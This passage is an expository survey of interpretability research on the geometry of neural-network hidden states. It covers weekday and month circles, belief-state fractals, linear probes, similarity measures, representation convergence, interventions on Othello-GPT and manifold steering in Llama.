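The month circle therefore corresponds geometrically to the calendar but plays no part in the addition, which the model does on circles that don't match the calendar. A geometric test that found the month circle would have suggested the wrong operation. However, the study covers only one model and questions that count forwards. It doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February, and the threshold for selecting neurons may have excluded some with long periods.

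A follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), tested Llama on harder month questions, with sums of up to 96. The model answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of the questions overall. Training it further on the correct answers made the decimal circles sharper. This training could have rewarded a switch to circles of period 12, but it improved the model's existing method instead.

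### Belief states

A network that predicts text must usually deal with uncertainty, unlike one that adds numbers, where the inputs determine the answer. Researchers can study how it does this by training it on sequences from a source they designed. One such source is a *hidden Markov model*, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a letter at each step. An observer who sees only the letters can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is her *belief state*.

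A source called Mess3 has three hidden states (1, 2 and 3) and three letters (A, B and C). With one choice of settings, the source stays in the same state at each step with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's letter (A for state 1, B for 2, C for 3) with probability 0.6 and each other letter with probability 0.2.

Each new letter changes the belief in a fixed way. As Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write it, the new belief is

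η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and x is the letter. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the source moves from state i to state j and emits x. The denominator is the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

If the observer starts with equal probabilities and sees an A, her belief becomes (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). If she then sees a B, she first accounts for the source's possible moves, which changes her belief to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). She then multiplies these numbers by the chances of a B in each state, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and rescales the result.

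| Letters seen | Belief in state 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| B, A | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Unlike additions, these operations depend on order. They still compose, so we can update for A and then B by multiplying by T⁽ᴬ⁾T⁽ᴮ⁾ and rescaling once at the end. No later letter exactly undoes an earlier one, so the updates, like Sun's changes of brightness, form a monoid rather than a group.

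### The predicted geometry and the linear read-out

Three probabilities that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each of the three possible letters maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it, so there are nine copies after two letters, 27 after three, and so on. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, which researchers can calculate before they look at any network.

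Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3's next letter, then used linear regression to map its 64-number final states to the correct beliefs. The projected states reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a triangle with sides 1.41 long. The error fell during training and was similar when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent all the states to the centre of the triangle.

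Testing a network on Mess3 can't show whether it stores beliefs or only its prediction of the next letter. In our example, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.26 + 0.22 × (belief in state 1), so either can be computed from the other with a linear formula. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a bit that records whether they differ. It has 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones.

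A network trained on this source kept such beliefs apart. Distances between the projected states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The researchers found this belief geometry only when they concatenated the states of all layers, not in any single layer. The task does not require a linear arrangement, because someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves it without one.

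Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on the sources tested. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 sources, and the model had to infer the pattern from the letters alone. Linear maps from the hidden states predicted the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. When the beliefs were shuffled, R² was very low. Replacing the belief part of the hidden state with an unrelated belief made the model's predictions much worse, while inserting the correct belief left them about as good as before.

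The number of possible beliefs grows quickly when several processes run at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources, each needing a belief with two free dimensions, into a single stream of 432 symbols. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the network's states. Separate beliefs are enough because the sources are independent, so each symbol's operation splits into five, one acting on each belief. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves a similar result for two agents that respond to each other, provided that the beliefs about them start out uncorrelated.

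### How a transformer updates its beliefs

The fractal arrangement is a geometric finding, although a linear read-out doesn't determine the distances between the network's own hidden states. The update rule is algebraic. If the read-out is accurate, the square for each letter commutes, meaning that applying the letter's update to the read-out gives the same result as running the network on that letter and then reading out its new state. This doesn't show that the network itself performs the updates. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that they had not tested whether it does.

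A transformer can't simply apply the rule letter by letter, because no layer can use its own output from the previous position. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that a one-layer transformer's attention mechanism handles Mess3 by starting from the belief before any letters and adding a separate correction for each letter seen so far. The correction for a letter n places back shrinks by the factor (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state.

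With our settings the factor is 0.55ⁿ. For the letters A and B, the sum of corrections gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), close to the exact (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). But after a long run of As, it gives state 1 a probability of 0.93, when the correct value is 0.82. This is because the sum counts each A as new evidence, although the earlier As had already made another one likely. So the states after attention form a different fractal from the one for correct beliefs, and the rest of the layer bends it into the correct one.

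The theory also predicts that a single attention head should fail when x is greater than 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the corrections alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a network with one head did perform worse in this case, and that a second head fixed the problem by supplying the negative corrections. The network's states match the update rule, but the network computes them differently, by adding up all the evidence at once and then correcting the total.

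A probe can read beliefs accurately along directions that the network does not use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried to change the original Mess3 network's predictions by moving its state along the directions found by ordinary linear regression. These directions gave an almost perfect read-out and the sharpest picture of the fractal, but moving the state along them had virtually no effect. Over 90% of the probe's weight lay on a single direction along which the states hardly varied. When the researchers penalised large weights, the read-out error rose about fortyfold and the triangle looked distorted, but moving the state now changed the predictions mostly as the theory required.

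Such tests must also compare the network's output with the right probabilities. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) distinguishes the belief before a letter appears from the belief afterwards. If an experimenter sets a Mess3 network's state to certainty about state 1, the network should give A a probability of 0.6 if the source is about to emit from that state, but 0.48 if the source has yet to make its next transition. Confusing the two beliefs would make a correct network appear wrong.

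*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) comes closer to testing algebraic correspondence. The networks had to predict several events that depended on one hidden cause. When the researchers moved the hidden state by set amounts along the direction that encoded belief in that cause, the predictions for events the network had not yet seen changed together, in the proportions that Bayes's rule requires. In these networks, moving the state therefore had the same effect as a change of belief should have.

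## Probes and similarity measures: what the shape of hidden states shows

Researchers have traced calculations through the weights only in small networks and in small parts of large ones. Most of what we know about the hidden states of large models comes from probes and similarity measures, which compare the distances between states with another set of distances. Both methods examine only the states, so they give better evidence of how a network arranges its representations than of how it uses that arrangement.

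### How a linear probe works

A linear probe predicts a quantity y by multiplying each number in a hidden state by a weight and adding up the results:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

To train a probe, researchers run the network on inputs for which they know y and record the hidden states at one layer. They then choose the probe's weights and the constant b to minimize the squared errors, leaving the network unchanged. They test the probe on inputs they didn't use for training. The usual score is R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

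A probe must be tested on inputs that differ enough from those it was trained on. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone from networks' hidden states for satellite images. Two images of the same storm taken three hours apart look much alike, so a probe could score well by recognising storms from its training set. The researchers therefore put all the images of each storm in either the training set or the test set.

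The score also depends on how we encode the quantity. On the k = 1 weekday circle, a linear probe can read the day's position on the circle perfectly. But a linear probe for the day's number, from 0 to 6, reaches an R² of only 0.66 even if we fit it to all seven days, because no linear function on the plane increases steadily from Monday to Sunday.

### Comparing two tables of distances

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced *representational similarity analysis* (RSA) in 2008. Researchers measure the distance between the representations of every pair of items in one system, do the same in another, and correlate the two sets of distances. The method needs no fitted weights, and it can compare a brain with a network because the systems can have different numbers of units. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, class RSA as a measure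 of second-order isomorphism, Shepard's term for a match between relations.

With three days there are three pairs to compare.

| Pair | Days apart | Distance for k = 1 | Distance for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Tuesday and Thursday | 2 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| Monday and Thursday | 3 | 1.95 | 0.87 |

The distances on the k = 1 circle correlate with the calendar at 0.99, and those on the k = 2 circle at −0.63. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 100 items give 4,950 pairs. Researchers can estimate the chance level by shuffling the item names in one table and recomputing the correlation.

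RSA would thus rate the k = 2 circle as a poor match for the week, even though a single rotation adds a day on that circle. A linear probe trained on the k = 2 states to read positions on the k = 1 circle would also fail, with an R² of 0.

### Circles, colours and maps in large models

The best-known geometric findings in language models date from before 2025. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues reported on the arrangement of colour words. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the Llama 2 models to read the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of events. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that weekdays and months form circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

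In a later research post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, collects more examples from many groups and describes the evidence for curved structure as "abundant and undeniable". In language models, the years of history and the positions of characters in a line of text lie along smooth curves. In image models, colours lie on smooth surfaces ordered by hue, saturation and lightness. In a model trained on genomes, species are arranged according to the tree of life.

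Researchers have since turned to where the circles come from and what they do. Regularities in text are enough to produce a circle of months, and Llama 3.1 8B adds months without using its month circle. The maps of places could also come from word statistics, which contain information about which cities are near each other.

Methods that look for single directions can miss these curves. A *sparse autoencoder* describes each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder split this curve among 23 directions. The automatic labels for these directions included "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and one for legal party names such as "Petitioner", but none mentioned rhyme.

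### A test against a physical system

Yao and colleagues test whether a structure holds under extreme conditions, whereas most of these studies test whether it appears on average. Their dataset, TC-Bench, combines infrared satellite images of tropical cyclones from 1980 to 2024 with records of each storm's wind speed and central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

They call a network's states *structurally isomorphic* to a physical system if

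h = Ay + ε

Here y lists the physical quantities and h is the hidden state. A is a linear map that sends different physical states to different hidden states. The error ε and its rate of change with y must both be small on average. The same A must work for both weak and strong storms. A may stretch some directions more than others, so it need not preserve distances.

If a network meets this definition, a single linear probe L can recover the physical state from the hidden state. The researchers derive three tests from this.

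| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Static fidelity | The probe reads the central pressure from one image | Stable errors above 980 hPa; larger and more variable ones below |
| Dynamic coherence | The change in the read-out over three hours matches the change in pressure | Errors rise below 980 hPa, with a spike below 920 hPa |
| Manifold consistency | Read-outs of pressure and wind obey a known relation | Off by about 20% above 980 hPa and 55% below |

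In the third test, the relation is that if two storms have the same central pressure, the one nearer the equator should have stronger winds.

The second test concerns changes that occur in the weather. The network encodes each image separately and doesn't have to perform an operation to produce the change. Because the probe is linear, its error in the change is the difference between its errors at the two times. If its estimates are 10 hPa too high both times, the change is exactly right, but if they are 5 hPa too high and then 5 hPa too low, the change is wrong by 10 hPa.

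The same decline occurred in all the general-purpose vision models tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, and with more flexible probes. Although strong storms look alike from above, the images did contain some of the missing information, since a network trained from scratch to read pressure from them made smaller errors on strong storms. In DINOv3, the states for strong storms lay closer together and varied in about 60% fewer effective dimensions. An ordinary test of generalisation had not revealed the problem, because probes trained on data from all but one weather agency still did well on the agency left out.

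Yao and colleagues call success on such tests necessary but not sufficient for structural isomorphism, so failure counts against isomorphism but success doesn't establish it. Taken literally, the definition requires the whole hidden state to depend on the physical quantities, apart from a small error. A probe can succeed if just one direction in the state follows the pressure, and the rest could represent cloud texture or coastlines. Passing also wouldn't show that the model uses the pressure.

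### Whether different models share one geometry

Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. If they are right, the arrangement of hidden states would depend more on the world than on the network.

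To test this, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two models shared. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models. Later studies accept that this overlap is greater than chance but disagree about what it means.

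Some similarity measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give high scores to unrelated states. CKA compares two tables of similarities between all pairs of items, much as RSA compares distances. Gröger and colleagues show that its chance level rises with the ratio of dimensions to items, which reached 8 in these comparisons. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. So larger models can seem more alike merely because they are wider and deeper.

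To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions among the pictures, repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers, and recorded the scores. They used a threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as 0. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

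After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the whole geometry.

Even the shared neighbours may be only roughly similar items. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same queries but searched for neighbours among as many as 15 million items. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 1.35 to 0.08 shared neighbours out of ten. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. The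 overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, did not show this drop.

The overlap between vision and language remained stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the items within them differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

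*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons confused whether a measure is local or global with whether it uses exact distances. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. To separate the two distinctions, the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure counts the links shared by two models' *minimum spanning trees*, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The overlap also tended to rise with model size, even after calibration.

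They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared link a weight:

weight = exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the rule stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link's weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour measure kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree measure kept almost as much. Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter rule lowers every imperfect match. More importantly, the rise with model size also flattened.

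*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, disputes part of each critique. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the supposedly global measure was mostly local. The drop that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to the size of the collection. In a larger collection, the ten nearest items lie closer together, so small differences between the models matter more.

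Shi and colleagues also argue that the correction for choosing the best layer can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language models or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

These studies give stronger evidence that representations agree on roughly which items are neighbours than that they agree on the distances between items. Even the rough agreement may come partly from the test data, since people wrote the captions to describe the pictures.

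### Features that take up little space

A similarity measure gives most weight to whatever spreads the states farthest apart, which may not be what matters most to the computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments, published a year earlier, in which most of the same researchers trained a small network to give two independent yes-or-no answers about each input. One answer depended on an easy feature, which the network could compute as a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other on a hard feature, which required a strongly non-linear calculation.

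The network learned both the easy feature and the hard one, and answered perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the answers, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation among the hidden states and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the states along the directions in which they varied most showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little sign of the hard one.

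To see how this affects distances, suppose each feature has its own axis. The easy feature moves the state by 3.16 units and the hard one by 1 unit, so the easy one causes ten times as much variance. Two inputs are then 1 unit apart if they differ only in the hard feature, 3.16 if they differ only in the easy one, and 3.32 if they differ in both. The distances hardly reflect the hard feature, although it determines half of the network's answers.

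RSA can therefore mislead us about which networks do the same thing. In RSA, the network trained on both tasks appeared very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks appeared less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks, even though the hard-task networks all solved the same problems.

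The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can draw its intermediate boundaries in different places. Different choices discard different information, so no map can fully turn one set of states into the other.

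This also matters for comparing models with brains, where researchers often use the similarity between two people's brains as the highest score they could expect from a model. If the two brains carry out some computations in incompatible ways, a model can reach that score and still lack those computations.

### Correct operations on encrypted data

In these experiments, a probe designed to find the hard feature could still have read it. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as a more extreme example. Such a scheme lets a computer combine encrypted messages without the secret key and obtain an encryption of the correct result, as *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) explains. In the additive version, the computer can add messages and multiply them by constants.

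One additive scheme, Paillier encryption, can be worked through with numbers far too small to be secure. Take n = 15 and messages from 0 to 14. To encrypt a message m, choose a random number r that shares no factor with 15 and compute

code = (1 + 15m) · r¹⁵, keeping only the remainder after division by 225

| Message | How we get the code | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Encrypt with r = 2 | 158 |
| 2 | Encrypt with r = 7 | 58 |
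| 3 | Encrypt with r = 4 | 154 |
| 5 | Multiply 158 by 154 | 32 |
| 5 | Multiply 58 by 154 | 157 |

To add two messages, we multiply their codes and again keep the remainder after division by 225. The results, 32 and 157, both decrypt to 5. If D stands for decryption, then

D(code₁ × code₂) = D(code₁) + D(code₂)

with sums that wrap around at 15. Decryption is therefore an exact homomorphism. But the distances between codes are useless. The two codes for 2 lie 100 apart, while 158, a code for 2, is next to 157, a code for 5. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can find the messages in practice without the key.

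Fully homomorphic encryption schemes allow any sequence of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. A system can therefore compute systematically even if no linear probe could read its intermediate results, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. Allowing any map doesn't solve the problem either, since Sutter and colleagues showed that with unrestricted maps we can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

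The encryption example shows only that correct operations don't require a readable geometry. Nobody has suggested that ordinary training produces encryption. Lampinen and colleagues point out that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many purposes, and that similar practical limits may push brains and networks towards simpler formats. Experiments are needed to determine how readable a trained network is.

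### Structure that the network does not use

Probes can also mislead by finding information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the last hidden state of a network is (a, b, c), and the network computes its two answers from a and b alone, while c happens to follow the brightness of the image. A probe that gives c a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 will read the brightness perfectly, on new images as well as old ones. But changing c won't change either answer.

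Real networks can hold a lot of such unused information. In the network with the easy and the hard feature, the last layer produces only two numbers, each a weighted sum of the hidden state, so all but two dimensions of that state must be irrelevant to the answers, as Lampinen and colleagues note. Earlier layers also pass on information about the input that later layers may never use, and some of it may be neatly arranged. Testing the probe on new inputs can't show whether the network uses the information, only that it is present.

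A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. If images of strong storms usually show a clear eye, a probe for pressure could score well by responding to the eye. It would then give similar readings for two storms with equally clear eyes but different pressures.

Lampinen and colleagues treat a pattern of activity as a representation only if researchers can reliably decode it and changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. This standard can still miss features, because researchers usually choose what to change based on what their probes and plots have already shown. They may never test a feature that takes up little space in the hidden states.

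### Comparing transformations instead of distances

Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, asks whether a brain and a network respond in corresponding ways to the same change, such as from an inanimate object to an animal. RSA instead tests whether the distances between the same pictures are similar in both.

To define a change, Kamitani uses a third system, a model that assigns each picture or its caption a list of numbers. The difference d between two pictures in this system is the change. One linear map, B, predicts how d alters brain activity, and another, N, predicts how it alters the network's hidden state. A third map, T, translates brain activity into network states. If the two systems preserve the change, then

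T(B(d)) = N(d)

This is a commuting square. We can make the change in the brain and then translate the result to the network, or make the change directly in the network. To compute the score, we divide the average gap between the two results by the gap after shuffling the changes, then average this ratio with the one from the same test in the opposite direction. A score of 0 means the square commutes perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than after shuffling.

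Kamitani first tried the score on artificial data, where each item had a position, a size, an orientation and a colour. The artificial brain kept all four properties, while the networks differed in which ones they kept.

| What the network keeps | RSA | Score for position | Score for size, orientation and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Position only | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.56–0.57 |
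| Everything except position | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.59 |

RSA gives the second and third networks middling values but doesn't show which properties each one lacks, while the new score does. However, the network in the last row kept nothing and scored about 0.58 instead of 1, so a score well below 1 doesn't always mean that two systems share a transformation.

The main study used brain scans of five people looking at photographs. Kamitani fitted the maps on 1,200 images and tested them on all 2,450 ordered pairs drawn from 50 other images. The scans covered five visual areas, and the comparison used eight layers from each of three vision networks. Kamitani made all the main choices using the first person's data and kept them fixed for the other four.

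Changes in whether the object was animate matched best, with an average score of 0.39 (lower is better). The other five properties averaged between 0.52 and 0.72. Changes in animacy and real-world size matched best between higher visual areas and deeper layers, while changes in brightness and fine detail matched best between the first visual area and earlier layers. Changes in whether people could hold or ride an object scored about 0.73, so properties related to meaning did not always match well.

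Animacy's lead depends on the choice of system. One of the three systems Kamitani used could not predict four of the six properties, but its scores still count towards the averages. With DreamSim, a model of human similarity judgements and the only system that could predict all six, texture scored higher than animacy (0.40 against 0.37). Kamitani accepts this and treats the choice of system as part of the question.

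The test is closer to algebraic correspondence than RSA is, but it doesn't show that either system performs an operation. The two pictures in a pair usually show different objects, and neither the brain nor the network turns one into the other. For a single property, every change is a larger or smaller step along the same direction. Since all the maps are linear, the score mostly depends on whether one direction in brain activity maps to one direction in the network. The test doesn't check composition either, because the difference between pictures 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3 always equals the difference between 1 and 3. Kamitani suggests recording from brains while experimenters control the change. They could, for example, rotate one object by 30°, then by another 30°, and check whether the same operation accounts for both steps.

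## Interventions: whether the network uses the structure that was found

Probes and similarity measures read hidden states without changing them. Researchers can also edit a hidden state in the way the supposed structure implies, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes as it would if the world had changed accordingly. If the network doesn't use the structure, the edit should make no difference, even if a probe can read the structure accurately.

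### Turning the weekday circle

Suppose a network represents the current day on the k = 1 circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Rotating Monday's state by 102.9° gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday's state, so the network should answer "Wednesday" when we ask what day it is. Two rotations of 51.4° should give the same answer.

If we make both turns at the same layer, this last check can't fail, because two one-day turns produce exactly the same numbers as a single two-day turn. It can fail if we fit the one-day and two-day operations separately, as Sun did for changes of hue, or if we have the network compute one of the steps. For example, we can turn Monday's state by 51.4° and ask the network for the next day. If the network adds days on this circle, it should start from the edited state and output "Wednesday".

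Such tests can fail in three ways, one of which is that the edit has no effect. This happened when Emneby and colleagues moved a network's state along the directions found by an accurate probe. The network may not use those directions, or it may take the same information from a copy elsewhere.

An edit may also have the wrong effect. Suppose the network represents the day on two circles of equal size, with k = 1 and k = 2, and scores each day by adding cosines, as the modular addition networks do. If we rotate only the first circle by two days, it points to Wednesday while the second still points to Monday. Thursday then gets the highest score (1.25, compared with 0.78 for Monday and 0.10 for Wednesday) because it is next to Wednesday on the first circle and next to Monday on the second. An experimenter who knew only about the first circle might wrongly conclude that the network didn't use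 that circle.

Finally, an edit may change one answer but not another that should follow from it. After we move Monday to Wednesday on the circle, the network may answer "Wednesday" when we ask for the day but "Tuesday" when we ask for the day after, because it works out the second answer from the word "Monday" in the prompt. The circle then affects the first answer, but the network doesn't use it to add days.

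### A definition of a learned world model

Researchers often describe the structure they are looking for as a "world model", without agreeing on what the term means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a formal definition. A world state w produces an input α(w), such as a text or a photograph. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into a hidden state, and the second part, f₂, turns the hidden state into an output. The hidden states contain a world model M if there are two functions, φ and g, such that

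φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here φ simplifies the world, for instance by reducing a living room to a robot's position on a floor plan, and g computes the same simplified description from the hidden state. The equation expresses a commuting diagram and makes M a homomorphic image of the world. Both functions must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher chose beforehand, because otherwise almost anything would count as a world model. For g, this is often the class of linear functions, which makes g a linear probe.

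Further conditions exclude cases that are trivial in other ways.

| Condition | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function reads M from the input | Structure that was already in the data |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads M from the output | Structure that the task itself asks for |
| Causal | M determines some aspect of the output that varies | Structure that the network ignores |

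The first condition is harder to meet than it seems, because tables of how often words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. Li and colleagues therefore say it would take more work to show that the maps of places in language models are learned in this sense. The weekday circle can fail the second condition, because if a network outputs the name of a day, a simple function can compute the position on the circle from that output.

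Their example of a causal model is a single neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation followed the reviewer's mood. The network wrote positive reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron at one value and negative reviews when they fixed it at another. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, so the model is causal but not *causally complete*, which would require M to determine the whole output.

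Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. A network can therefore meet all these conditions by representing the current state of the world, even if it has no operation that turns one state into the next. Algebraic correspondence would also require such an operation.

### Editing an Othello board

The same three researchers and three colleagues published the best-known intervention of this kind in 2023. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they wanted to know whether the network relied on superficial statistics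 of the move lists or kept track of the board, which was never included in its input.

Non-linear probes could read the whole board from the hidden states. When the researchers edited a state to change a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe might itself have computed the board. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues answered this concern by showing that linear probes could also read the board, and that edits along linear directions changed the moves in the same way. This worked only if the probes classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

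A linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from a state that separately stores whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. If we write +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for an opponent's, and +1 for black's turn and −1 for white's, then the product of the two numbers is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can add these numbers but can't multiply them.

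Later studies examined how much of the board the network had to compute. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that uses when each square was played and by whom, but leaves every disc its original colour. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the network computes the colour changes. The evidence for a world model was strongest for the "mine" and "yours" labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board.

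According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research shows that the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find the legal moves. The edits test the second step. Testing the first would require editing the board, playing another move, and checking whether the network flips the discs that the move should flip on the edited board. Li and colleagues also note that Othello-GPT relies on unreliable shortcuts despite having an internal board.

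### Steering along a curve or a straight line

Linear steering, a common intervention on language models, moves a state in a straight line by adding a fixed vector. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the edit instead follows the curve on which the network's states lie.

On the k = 1 circle, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday lies in the direction between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is only 0.22 from the centre, so the signal for those days is weak. If the state contains all three weekday circles with equal radii, the halfway point is half Monday and half Thursday, with nothing from the days between. Moving the state along the straight line should then make the answer jump from Monday to Thursday, while moving it along the curve should take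 the answer through Tuesday and Wednesday.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the states at layer 28 over all questions with that answer, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities. For weekdays and months, these also formed a ring, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring answers. The researchers then moved the state from one answer to another in 50 steps and recorded the outputs.

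To measure how unnatural an output was, they compared it with the nearest point on the output curve, using

d(p, q) = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two distributions give to answer i. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical. The table gives the average over each path, as well as the correlation between distances among hidden states and distances along the output curve.

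| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Unnaturalness, along the curve | Unnaturalness, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved the answer through the intermediate values in order, while linear steering made it jump. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for hidden states that would move the output smoothly along its curve. The resulting paths followed the curve of hidden states more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays). The fit was weaker for ages (0.47 versus 0.24).

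The same contrast appeared in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Moving the hidden state along the curve made the car move smoothly up the hill, while moving it along a straight line made the car blur and then jump to its destination. Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, explains that some straight paths run into the state for an entirely different position, and the car then appears there. The curve folds back on itself, so the states for the two ends of the valley are close together. Straight-line distances between states therefore had almost no correlation (0.06) with distances along the output curve.

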